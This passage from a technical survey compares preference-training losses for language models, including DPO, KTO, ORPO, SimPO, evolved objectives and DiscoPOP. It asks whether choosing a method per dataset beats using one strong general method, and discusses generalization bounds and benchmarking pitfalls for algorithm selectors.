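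Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight methods separately, trying at least six values of β and usually several learning rates. They trained Llama and Mistral models on UltraFeedback, a small Llama model on summaries of Reddit posts, and two Qwen models on maths. The whole project used about 651 days of processor time.

Several known differences between methods turned out to depend on the training procedure. ORPO won 14.8% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8B Llama model when it was used without a separate SFT stage, as its designers intended. When Gorbatovski and colleagues put a normal SFT stage first and kept only the preference part of ORPO's loss, it won 24.1%, and DPO won 23.4%. In a related experiment, they added an adjustable β to ORPO and to ASFT, another method without a reference model. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.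 On the Reddit summaries, ASFT gained 43 points.

After tuning, pairwise and pointwise methods still performed differently. Pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) have losses that depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise methods (APO-zero, ASFT, NCA and Cal-DPO) push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons when trained with pairwise methods and 13.5% to 17.3% with pointwise methods. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap, which would happen one time in 70 if the grouping were unrelated to performance.

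Pairwise methods outperformed the others mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On the Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. Results were mixed for a 3B model trained on the harder UltraFeedback data, but the pairwise methods were clearly ahead with the 8B Llama and 7B Mistral models. In maths, the two groups' results overlapped at 7B, and the pairwise methods led at 14B.

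Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to prompt bias, the tendency of all responses to one prompt to score higher than all responses to another. A pairwise loss subtracts the score of one response from the score of another response to the same prompt, so the bias cancels. A pointwise loss trains the model to reduce the bias, which uses some of the model's capacity. A small model can't learn the hard examples with either loss, and a large model has enough capacity to reduce the bias and still learn them.

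Tests of the idea used artificial data and tiny neural networks, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. All the losses ranked responses equally well when there was no prompt bias. With prompt bias, the pairwise losses did better in networks with about three hidden units, but this advantage disappeared in larger networks.

This is close to what a selector needs, since a measurable property of the data changes the size of the gap between the methods. But it doesn't change which method is better. Developers should use a pairwise method when their data has strong prompt bias, and they lose nothing by using it when there is none.

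The amount of SFT data had a less regular effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained starting models on 1% to 100% of about 208,000 conversations. With 10%, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data results. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO. A developer with very little SFT data therefore has some reason to avoid ORPO and SimPO, but not DPO.

### Seventeen algorithms on two datasets

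Testing selection directly requires training the same methods on different preference datasets. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, did this with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they tried three values of each of three settings. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on the Anthropic HH dialogue dataset. They then used two reward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to measure how often each trained model beat its SFT version on 200 prompts.

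The table shows the win rates, in percent, of four of the algorithms. SGRPO belongs to the GRPO family, and REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The version of DPO in this study collects new preferences during training.

| Method | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 | 65 | 63 |
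| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 | 66 | 64 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 | 66 | 48 |

On the 7B judge's scores, GRPO is the single best method (the single best solver, or SBS), with an average win rate of 71.5%. A perfect selector (the virtual best solver, or VBS) would use GRPO for summaries and either DPO or REINFORCE for dialogue, and would average 72.0%, half a point more. On the 2B judge's scores, REINFORCE is the single best method at 65.0%, and a perfect selector would average 66.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so neither gap is distinguishable from zero.

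With the 7B judge, IPO and DPO both score 69% on summaries, but IPO scores only 51% on dialogue. Selecting IPO for summaries therefore gains nothing over DPO, and using it on the wrong dataset could lose 18 points. With the 2B judge, IPO scores four points higher than DPO on summaries, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

Choosing a good general method matters much more than matching methods to the two datasets. With the 7B judge, the algorithms' average win rate was about 58%. GRPO's was 14 points higher, and picking the best algorithm for each dataset would add only another half point.

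### Results that change with the data

Some studies do report changes in ranking. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) used DPO, IPO and KTO to train CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to ignore misleading text in images. For example, if someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog, CLIP may label it a cat. On images with computer-generated lettering, KTO had the highest average accuracy (51.7%), followed by IPO (51.1%) and DPO (49.0%). On real-world images with misleading text, IPO was highest (67.5%), followed by KTO (66.3%) and DPO (65.4%).

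The reversal between KTO and IPO is small, and Afzali and colleagues used a single seed. The training data were the same in both cases, so a selector that examined only those data could not have distinguished the two. Choosing the better method for each kind of image would have improved on IPO's average by only 0.3 points.

When papers contradict each other, the difference can also look like an effect of the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did much better than DPO on maths after training on AI-labelled pairs. But in *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) found that DPO beat KTO and ORPO when they trained models to reason about maths. They made many of their rejected answers by replacing the digits in a correct reasoning step with random ones, so very few of their labels were wrong.

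These results fit the theory that KTO suits noisy labels and DPO suits clean ones. However, the two studies also used different base models, prompts and settings, any of which could explain the difference. To test the theory, researchers need to vary only the label noise.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the two responses in 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of UltraFeedback pairs and gives every method the same corrupted data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also uses the same swaps for every method. *PLC-DPO* also varies response quality, training on both Anthropic HH and a version with better preferred responses to the same prompts. Both papers propose their own methods, so independent researchers should repeat the comparisons. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, added noise never changed the ranking of the sigmoid loss and DPO.

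Random swaps may also be a poor model of real mistakes. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained controllers for a simulated moon lander from comparisons between actions. One version used only the comparisons, and another added a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The table shows both versions' final scores for different causes of labeling error, with about 25% of the labels wrong in each case.

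| Labels | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 262 | 258 |
| Random mistakes | 70 | 259 |
| Mistakes on near-ties | 258 | 261 |
| Bias towards one position | 250 | 263 |

The noise rate alone would be a misleading basis for choosing a method here. Randomly swapped labels ruined the version without a critic, but the same share of swaps barely affected it when they fell on close pairs. Human labelers tend to make mistakes on close pairs, so an experiment with random swaps may exaggerate the need for a noise-resistant method.

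The version with the critic would be a good general choice for this task, since its four-point deficit on clean labels is within the margin of error. On a simulated running robot, though, its performance dropped more when labels were scarce. With about 10% of the comparisons, it kept 77% of its full-data score, while the version without a critic kept 99%. There may therefore be a trade-off between handling noisy labels and handling scarce ones, at least in control tasks. Alfano and colleagues also used control tasks, in the MuJoCo physics simulator, to search for specialised losses. The same trade-off may not arise for language models, because they start from extensive pretraining.

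### How false specialists arise

Differences in default settings can make the best method appear to depend on the dataset. Suppose that DPO and KTO can both reach 60% on datasets A and B when tuned, but with default settings DPO scores 60% on A and 55% on B, while KTO scores 55% on A and 60% on B. A selector trained on the default results would learn to choose DPO for A and KTO for B, although tuning either method for each dataset would achieve 60% on both.

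Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings for DPO did not carry over between datasets, so tuning can easily distort a comparison between methods. Equal effort in tuning reduces the problem but may not remove it, because three values of β may include a nearly ideal one for one method and miss the useful range of another.

Using too few seeds produces the same illusion. Li trained the 3B model with DPO twice, and it scored 16.5% and 12.4%. KTO's only run scored 15.3%, so DPO beats KTO with one seed and loses to it with the other. At 1.5B, KTO beat IPO with one of three seeds and lost with the other two. If those three runs had come from three datasets, a reader might have concluded that KTO was the better method for one of the datasets.

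Repeated runs help only if they differ. Li found that the software ordered the training data the same way regardless of the seed, so most repeated runs were exact copies. At 1.5B parameters, SimPO had appeared to score 43.4% every time. After Li fixed the fault, three runs scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%.

Finally, the method that scores highest will usually vary between datasets even if all the methods are equally good. If eight equal methods are tested on four datasets and chance decides which scores highest on each, the probability that the same method scores highest on all four is 1 in 512.

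The same effect inflates the SBS–VBS gap, because the VBS takes the highest score on each dataset and so collects the luckiest errors. For equally good methods with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected gap is approximately

c · s · (1 − 1/√k)

Here s is the standard error of one score, k is the number of datasets, and c is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of methods (c is 1.16 for five methods and 1.42 for eight). Five equally good methods tested on two datasets, with a standard error of 3.2 points per score, would show a gap of about 1.1 points. Of the gaps in Spangher and colleagues' results, 0.5 is smaller than this and 1.5 is larger.

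Adding datasets makes this bias worse. With 20 datasets, the same five methods would show a gap of 2.9 points, because the errors average out for the SBS but not for the VBS. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the winner for each dataset on one set of runs and test prompts, then measuring the gap on another. They should also test directly whether the difference between two methods changes between datasets, because a significant win on one dataset and an insignificant win on another do not show that the difference changed.

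### How much a selector could gain

The gaps between the best single method and a perfect choice are small in all of these comparisons. The table's scores are averages over the conditions that changed. Each row uses its own measure, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

| What changed | SBS | VBS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: summaries or dialogue, 7B judge | 71.5 | 72.0 | 0.5 |
| Dataset: summaries or dialogue, 2B judge | 65.0 | 66.5 | 1.5 |
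| Test images: artificial or real lettering | 59.3 | 59.6 | 0.3 |
| Test task: GSM8K or MATH | 42.3 | 42.5 | 0.2 |
| Model size: 7B or 14B, maths | 31.5 | 31.5 | 0 |
| Model size: 0.5B to 7B, strict scoring | 45.8 | 48.1 | 2.3 |

Only the dataset rows are direct evidence on whether to match methods to data. They suggest that always picking the best method for each dataset would add at most one or two points of win rate on datasets like these, and possibly nothing. Yeh and Li's comparison of eight algorithms on four datasets also found very little to gain from matching.

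This limit may not hold for more extreme data, where the gaps between methods could be larger. The large comparisons used ordinary sets of pairs with moderate noise, and none tested many well-tuned methods on datasets with only a few hundred pairs or with 40% of the labels wrong.

The largest gap in the table comes from model size. It is measured across the four methods that Li ran at every size, and it depends on SimPO's strict score at 7B. Even if that result is correct, it is not a reason to build a selector that examines datasets, because a developer knows the model's size in advance and can compare a few methods once, then use the best one for every dataset used to train that model.

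A dataset-based selector would be harder to build if the best method changes with model size. Its designers would want to collect training examples from small models, because each run takes little computing power. In Li's experiments, runs took 4 minutes on the 0.5B model and more than five hours on the 7B model. But if the best method for a small model is often the wrong one for a large model, the designers would have to repeat the experiments at full size.

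## Learning a training objective for one kind of data

Choosing carefully among existing losses gains little if they all perform about equally well, but a developer can also create a new loss for a particular kind of data. Alfano and colleagues did this with an automated search, using a simulated robot whose true reward they could measure. Their scores allow a comparison between always choosing the best existing loss and using a single better one.

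### The three-legged ant

The robot, called Ant, has four legs. Alfano and colleagues trained one agent (the original) to run forward on all four and another (the target) to run without using the fourth. A modified version of the task heavily penalizes using that leg. On this version, the target earns about 3,900 points and the original about 1,700. The researchers want to make the original agent behave like the target using only preference data. This resembles fine-tuning a language model that is already competent but must adopt a new style.

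Each dataset has 1,280 pairs of recorded runs. A simulated judge compares their true rewards and marks one run in each pair as better.

- **Base:** each pair has one run from each agent.
- **Noisy:** the pairs are the same, but each label has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being reversed.
- **Mixed quality:** each run comes from an agent picked at random. About half the pairs compare the two agents, a quarter contain two target runs, and a quarter contain two original runs.

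The table shows the average true reward of 25 agents for each loss and dataset. RRHF is an early ranking loss, and R-DPO adds a length correction to DPO. The last column is the average of the four scores.

| Loss | Base | Mixed quality | 10% noise | 30% noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 | 2,724 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 | 2,713 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 | 2,685 |
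| SFT | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 | 2,603 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 1,953 | 2,595 |
| SLiC | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,135 | 2,299 |
| R-DPO | 2,606 | 2,107 | 2,099 | 1,667 | 2,120 |
| RRHF | 2,789 | 2,245 | 1,730 | 330 | 1,774 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 | 1,322 |

### Why imitation helps with noise but not with mixed quality

SFT, CPO and ORPO all train the model to imitate the preferred run, and they have the three best scores at 30% label noise. SimPO has no imitation term. It scores highest on the base and mixed-quality data, but its score collapses when the labels are noisy.

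Imitation limits the damage from a wrong label. If 30% of labels are reversed, about 30% of the runs that SFT copies come from the original agent, which has the wrong style but still runs competently. SFT's score falls with the share of target runs among those it copies, from 3,287 at 100% to 2,733 at 90%, 2,345 at 80% and 2,049 at 70%. In the mixed-quality data, the share is about 75% because a quarter of the pairs contain only original runs, and SFT scores 2,344. Noise and mixed quality therefore affect pure imitation in almost the same way, by lowering the share of target runs.

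Same-agent pairs and reversed labels affect a loss that only compares runs in very different ways. When both runs in a pair come from the original agent, training raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. The runs show the same gait, so the two effects largely cancel, and the pairs that compare different agents still push the policy towards the target's gait. A reversed label on one of those pairs pushes the policy away from that gait, and no term in the loss limits how improbable the gait can become. The policy can end up with movements that neither agent made, which would explain how SimPO scores thousands of points below the original agent before this training.

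This explanation has some gaps. Alfano and colleagues say in one place that SimPO has no SFT step and in another that it follows ten epochs of SFT, so it is unclear how much imitation preceded the collapse. They also tested five of the losses on Hopper, a one-legged robot trained from scratch. With 10% noise, SimPO scored about as well as CPO on Hopper (1,794 against 1,813), while DPO and IPO scored below 750. IPO and DPO had the best averages of the five on the ant's base, mixed-quality and 10%-noise data, but the worst on the same three kinds of data for Hopper.

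### A family of losses

To search for better losses, Alfano and colleagues first needed a space that contained the known ones. They started from the KL penalty in RLHF and replaced it with a Bregman divergence:

D(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ∇h(q) · (p − q)

Here h is a curved function called a mirror map, and D measures how far h(p) lies above the tangent to h at q. If h(p) is the sum of p · log p over all responses, D is the KL divergence. If h(p) is the sum of squares, D is the squared distance between the two distributions.

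The derivation of DPO still works with this more general penalty. The reward becomes

r(x, y) = β · u(π_opt(y|x)) − β · u(π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

where u is an increasing function determined by h, and is the logarithm in the KL case. As in DPO, the unknown term c(x) cancels when training compares two responses. A second version drops the reference model and adds an imitation term s, so that training maximizes

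s(π(y_w|x)) + λ · g( u(π(y_w|x)) − u(π(y_l|x)) )

The outer function g determines how strongly training reacts to a given margin. ORPO is the special case with s(p) = log p, u(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and g = log σ.

### Evolution with 256 objectives at a time

Alfano and colleagues represented s, u and g as small neural networks whose outputs can only rise as their inputs rise. They improved the networks with an evolution strategy.

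1. Draw 128 random changes to the networks' parameters, and both add and subtract each one. This gives 256 slightly different objectives.
2. Train an agent with each objective on the preference dataset.
3. Run each agent 100 times in the simulator and average its true reward.
4. Move the parameters towards the changes that raised the reward. If adding a change gives 3,100 points and subtracting it gives 2,900, the parameters move in the direction of that change, in proportion to the 200-point difference.

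They repeated this for 256 generations, so one search on the ant trained up to 65,536 agents. This is feasible only because the simulator is fast and the policies are small.

### Perfect selection against one better loss

DPO has the highest average of the nine existing losses, 2,724, so it is the single best solver (SBS). A perfect selector would use SimPO for the base and mixed-quality data, IPO for 10% noise and SFT for 30% noise. The virtual best solver (VBS) therefore averages

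(3,683 + 3,117 + 3,162 + 2,049) / 4 ≈ 3,003

The gain over DPO is 279 points, or 10%, and nearly half of it comes from the dataset with 30% noise. Without that dataset, IPO has the best average, and a perfect selector improves on it by only 2.5%.

Evolution produced a larger gain.

| Policy | Base | Mixed quality | 10% noise | 30% noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for everything | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 | 2,724 |
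| Perfect choice among nine losses | 3,683 | 3,117 | 3,162 | 2,049 | 3,003 |
| Objective evolved at 30% noise, for everything | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 | 3,607 |
| Perfect choice with evolved objectives included | 3,931 | 3,627 | 3,834 | 3,417 | 3,702 |

The objective evolved at 30% noise beats the perfect selector on every dataset, and by 20% on average. With that objective in the portfolio, perfect selection adds only 96 points, or 2.7%. All of that gain comes from the mixed-quality data, where an objective evolved on such data does better. A better general method therefore helped much more here than choosing perfectly among weaker ones, even though it came from a search for an objective specialized to one kind of data.

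Alfano and colleagues tuned each existing loss separately for each dataset but kept each evolved objective's settings fixed. "DPO for everything" therefore already includes some matching to the data, which makes the evolved objective's lead more impressive. But the search measured true reward on the ant task tens of thousands of times, and the final scores come from the same task. An objective fitted so closely to one task may not generalize beyond it.

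Much of the gain may also come from reweighting an old loss. When Alfano and colleagues fixed g = log σ, the search without an imitation term produced DPO again, and the search with one produced a version of CPO with different weights on its two terms. The reweighted CPO evolved at 10% noise averages 3,523, beats the perfect selector on all four datasets, and provides nine-tenths of the improvement from DPO to the best evolved objective. (Its scores at 20% and 30% noise are 3,280 and 3,279 with identical standard errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake.) A developer might have found most of the improvement by tuning those weights by hand.

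### What the evolved objectives have in common

With g free to change, the evolved objectives no longer resembled DPO. Let d = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Alfano and colleagues' simplified formulas both contain an imitation term with weight 0.82. The objective for mixed-quality data adds 1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³. The one for 30% noise adds about 1.39d² when d is positive and nothing when it is negative. (The printed formula omits this restriction to positive d, but the description of the gradients implies it.) The steeper these added terms are, the harder the objective pushes the two responses apart.

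| Objective | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Evolved on mixed quality | 4.70 | 2.12 | 3.44 | 7.34 |
| Evolved at 30% noise | 0 | 0 | 2.78 | 5.56 |

When the policy favors the response labeled worse, the objective for noisy data drops the comparison and only trains the policy to imitate the response labeled better, which makes sense if many such labels are wrong. Both evolved objectives make stronger updates as the policy favors the preferred response more, whereas DPO's updates get weaker.

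To test this feature separately, Alfano and colleagues built a loss by hand whose gradient with respect to the log-probabilities is constant, λ · log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). It averages 2,950 on the four datasets, more than any of the nine existing losses. DPO's loss also becomes nearly linear as β shrinks, since subtracting log 2 from it and dividing by β leaves roughly −h/2, where h is now the margin defined earlier. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats this limit as useful but less regularized, and does not recommend it as a default.

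### Transfer to language models

Alfano and colleagues then tried the evolved objectives on language models with 7 billion parameters. Those with a free outer function did poorly, and the reweighted versions of CPO performed much like CPO. They suspect that the objectives overfitted to the ant, whose datasets cover most of what it can do. A few thousand pairs cover a tiny part of what a language model can write, so optimizing harder on those pairs is riskier. The networks had also learned sensible values only for log-probabilities between −14 and −8, and were irregular outside that range.

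The general lessons transferred better than the formulas. Alfano and colleagues used them to build TA-MPO by hand, which maximizes

(1 − α(t)) · log π(y_w|x) + α(t) · log σ( β · [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − γ )

Here t is the share of training completed. Training gradually shifts from imitation to comparison, and a large γ keeps the comparison active after the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one. With the schedule α(t) = σ(20(t − 0.75)), comparison has less than 1% of the weight halfway through, 50% at three-quarters and over 99% at the end.

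On three combinations of model and dataset, this version won an average of 38.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, while DPO won 33.8%. After correcting for answer length, the averages were 31.2% and 31.1%, so most of the lead seems to come from longer answers. DPO had the best length-controlled score of the four existing losses in all three combinations, so selecting among those losses for each combination could not have beaten always using DPO on that measure.

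The simulator was a poor guide to the details, as the three schedules for α(t) show.

| Schedule | Average reward on the ant | Average win rate of language models |
|---|---|---|
| t | 2,846 | 35.1% |
| t² | 3,036 | 32.6% |
| σ(20(t − 0.75)) | 2,564 | 38.8% |

The ranking on language models is the exact reverse of the ranking on the ant. A developer who chose a schedule based on the simulator results would have picked t², which did worse than DPO on language models.

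### DiscoPOP

A search can also use language models from the start, but then it can test far fewer candidates. In 2024, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for about 100 loss functions, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each valid one, and scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. GPT-4 often combined ideas from its earlier attempts.

The best loss in the search scored 7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it won 10.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4, while DPO won 11.2%. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven losses that Lu and colleagues highlighted, but they chose it because it did consistently well on other tasks. It won 13.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and did slightly worse than DPO on summaries. These tasks influenced the choice of DiscoPOP, so they are not a fully independent test of it.

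DiscoPOP also has an odd shape that a human designer would probably have avoided. With z = β · h, its loss is

(1 − σ(z/0.05)) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(z/0.05) · e^(−z)

At the start of training, where z = 0, this loss rises with z. The first training steps therefore favour the rejected response, moving z towards a local minimum at about −0.12. Reaching that minimum shifts the odds towards the rejected response about 11-fold at β = 0.05, the value used in the search, and about 140,000-fold at β = 0.01. When Lu and colleagues trained a model at β = 0.01 to write positive film reviews, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspected that it was caught in such a minimum. DiscoPOP also failed at β = 2.5 and above.

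### Searches in 2026

Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu applied evolved mirror maps to reinforcement learning in *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school maths (GSM8K) and short programming problems (MBPP), and evolved a separate map for each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each of four penalties for moving away from the reference model.

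| Penalty | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 81.2 | 59.8 |
| Squared distance, chosen by hand | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| Neural mirror map, random | 85.1 | 60.1 |
| Neural mirror map, evolved | 85.5 | 60.8 |

Squared distance averages 73.45% across the two tasks, and choosing the best penalty for each task averages 73.75%. Evolution took 180 training runs per task and improved on a random map by only 0.4 points on one task and 0.7 on the other. It had 12 candidates per generation to adjust 380 parameters, so these small gains are weak evidence against larger searches. The gains over KL may also partly reflect the strength of the penalty, because the coefficient was 0.0001 for the neural maps and 0.01 for the KL penalty.

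Specialization has stronger support in a different field, the training of neural networks to solve routing and scheduling problems. There a program can score two solutions and label the better one, so the labels contain no mistakes. In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose losses for four families of problem. For each family, the model first searched for a loss on single pairs of solutions and then for a rule that weights the pairs. They ran the search at one problem size, then used the resulting objectives unchanged to train new networks at three sizes. The new objectives beat three hand-designed methods in all 12 cases.

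Choosing among the existing methods would also have helped here. At the problem sizes used for the search, solutions from the best single hand-designed method were on average 2.8% worse than a conventional solver's. A perfect choice among the three hand-designed methods would have reduced this gap to 2.0%, and the objectives that Gu and colleagues found reduced it to 1.8%. Selection alone achieves about three-quarters of the improvement because two of the three methods do very badly on job-shop scheduling, where their solutions are 37% and 56% worse than the solver's, compared with 8% for the third. The language-model comparisons contain few failures this large.

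Gu and colleagues conclude that objectives should be specific to the task. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because it tests each new objective against hand-designed methods, not against the objectives found for other families. The missing comparison matters because, in the ant results, an objective evolved on one dataset was the best on three.

The search is also becoming more automatic. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose, test and revise reinforcement learning algorithms for language models in a closed loop. If such searches become affordable at full scale, they could produce either a specialized method for each dataset or a stronger general one, depending on how many datasets each candidate algorithm must do well on.

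### Adapting to each example

A middle course is to use one method for every dataset but let it treat individual examples differently. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, proposed MetaAPO, which decides how much to rely on each existing pair and when to generate a new one. A small network converts the policy's current score on an existing pair into a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. The training loss is then

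w · (loss on the existing pair) + (1 − w) · (loss on the new pair)

If w is 0.3, the prompt has a 70% chance of getting new responses, and any new pair receives 70% of the weight. Every eight steps, the small network learns from recent results. It raises w for the kinds of pair where the policy scores better on the existing pair than on the new one, and lowers it in the opposite case.

On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 47.5% of comparisons after training with MetaAPO, 45.3% with PPO and 43.8% with online DPO. MetaAPO also needed 42% fewer new annotations than online DPO. Replacing the small network with a fixed formula reduced MetaAPO's win rate to 43.1%, and giving both pairs equal weight reduced it to 39.3%. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, MetaAPO beat PPO by only 0.6 points. The rule for updating w is also questionable, because it gives more weight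 to whichever pair the policy already ranks more confidently, which may not be the pair the policy can learn most from.

Other methods adapt the loss without generating new data. *AdaDPO* (2026) adds a few lines of code to DPO that rescale β for the preferred response and cap the adjustment. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair by checking how the policy's preference for a response changes at slightly higher and lower values of β. MixDPO, from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), selects one of two losses for each pair, using SFT for difficult pairs and preference training for the rest.

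Per-example methods can treat the noisy and clean parts of a dataset differently, whereas a selector for whole datasets has to choose one loss for both. They also don't need a collection of past datasets to learn from, because every training run supplies thousands of pairs. But they measure each pair with the policy or a reward model, and either can be wrong. Like KTO, they may also neglect correct pairs that the policy hasn't learned yet.

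## Whether a selection rule would hold on new datasets

A selector that learns patterns specific to its training datasets may do worse on a new dataset than a single fixed method. Preference training has too few datasets to measure this risk directly, but researchers in optimization have studied it with proofs and experiments.

### How the error grows with the portfolio

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, proved a limit on how far a selector's average score on its training instances can differ from its expected score on new instances from the same source. They call this difference the generalization error. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most about

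√( (d + κ) / N )

Here N is the number of training instances, κ is the number of algorithms in the portfolio, and d measures how flexible the selector is. Specifically, d is the size of the largest set of instances for which we can name two possible choices per instance and the designer's family of rules contains a rule for every combination of those choices. A single fixed rule has d = 0. For rules like SATzilla's, which predict each algorithm's performance from a weighted sum of m features, d is of order m · κ, so each added algorithm also makes the selector more complex.

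A large portfolio can overfit even when the selector has nothing to learn. Suppose a designer sorts 100 problems into 20 fixed groups and picks the best of many parameter settings for each group, so the selector only has to look up a problem's group. Each pick is based on about five problems, and the setting that did best on those five may have done so by chance. The error in an average of n results shrinks like 1/√n. With N problems and κ groups, n is about N/κ, so the error scales like √(κ/N).

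Balcan and colleagues' proof uses a more artificial case in which instances are numbers between 0 and 1, and a setting solves every instance no larger than itself. With four groups, the instances are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For the first group, the designer can use the setting 0.25, which solves the instance 0.25, or the setting 0.125, which doesn't. The designer has a similar choice for each of the other groups. The 16 combinations of settings produce all 16 patterns of success and failure on the four instances, so the designer can match any pattern, including one that arose by chance.

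κ therefore matters most when designers pick or tune the portfolio on the same instances that train the selector. A developer who fixes the methods and their settings beforehand largely avoids κ, but d still applies.

Balcan and colleagues also ran an experiment with CPLEX, a commercial solver for problems whose variables must be whole numbers. CPLEX splits a problem into smaller ones, which form a search tree, and a parameter between 0 and 1 affects which variable it splits on. The problems were simulated auctions in which the solver picks the winning bids. Half had 200 bids on 100 goods, and the other half had 400 bids on 200 goods. The portfolio held up to 20 values of the parameter, and the selector used 140 features of each problem to predict which value would give the smallest tree.

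They trained selectors on between 100 and 200,000 problems and tested them on 10,000 new ones. With 200,000 training problems, results on new problems kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten values, although the gap between training and test results widened. With 100 or 1,000 training problems, results on new problems got worse once the portfolio passed a certain size. Running the solver with each of ten values on the largest training set took two million runs.

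### Twenty datasets or two thousand

In preference training, an instance is a whole dataset. For a small selector with d + κ = 10, the formula gives an error of about 0.71 with 20 training datasets and 0.07 with 2,000. An error of 0.07 is seven points of win rate, but the earlier comparisons of methods suggest that perfect selection would gain one or two points. Reducing the error to one point would take 100,000 datasets.

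These figures are probably too pessimistic. The bound is proportional to the range of the scores, and a designer can apply it to each method's lead over DPO instead of its raw win rate. If no method differs from DPO by more than five points, the range is 0.1, and the error falls to about seven points with 20 datasets and 0.7 points with 2,000.

The bound also describes the worst case. For SATzilla, with 48 basic features, seven solvers and 4,811 problems, the formula gives 0.27, yet SATzilla won medals on new problems. So the bound means that good results on 20 preference datasets are weak evidence that a selector trained on them would work on others, but it doesn't show that the selector would fail.

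The theorem assumes that new instances come from the same distribution as the training instances. Selectors can do well under that condition. *LLM-Guided Graph Generation for Structure-Based Local Improvement Methods* (2026) trained and tested five selectors on the same distribution, and all five had win rates above 31%, compared with 17.8% to 22.3% for the best single configuration. A new preference dataset often has different prompts, labelers and source models, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

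### Test problems that resemble the training problems

Designers usually test a selector by training it on some instances and holding back the rest. The test is too easy if the held-back instances are near-copies of the training ones. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin and Cenikj, 2025) demonstrated this on COCO, a benchmark of 24 mathematical functions that algorithms try to minimize. Each function comes in many versions, often shifted copies of one another. Petelin and Cenikj took 15 versions of each function and trained models to rank five algorithms. They measured error as the share of algorithm pairs a model ranked in the wrong order, so random guessing scores 0.5.

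| Information available to the model | Error when training and test sets share functions |
|---|---|
| None (always predicts the average ranking) | 0.30 |
| Statistics meant to be uninformative | 0.13 |
| Standard features | 0.10 |
| Only which of the 24 functions it is | 0.05 |

The model in the last row was given only the identity of each function, so it could use the results of algorithms on other versions of the same function. When Petelin and Cenikj held out all versions of a function together, none of these models clearly beat the average ranking.

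Researchers could easily make the same mistake with preference data by cutting UltraFeedback and Anthropic HH into 50 pieces each, flipping a different share of the labels in each piece, and counting the result as 100 datasets. A selector could then identify UltraFeedback by its typical response length and pick the method that won on its other pieces.

Petelin and Cenikj also found that low prediction error can be misleading when scores depend on scale. A model that used only the spread of a function's values predicted how far each algorithm would finish from the minimum, with an error at least ten times smaller than the baseline's. But it ranked the algorithms no better than the baseline did, because it had learned only that algorithms finish farther from the minimum on functions with large values. Similarly, a selector that predicts reward-model scores could look accurate by recognizing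 datasets on which every method scores highly.

### Features that the algorithms ignore

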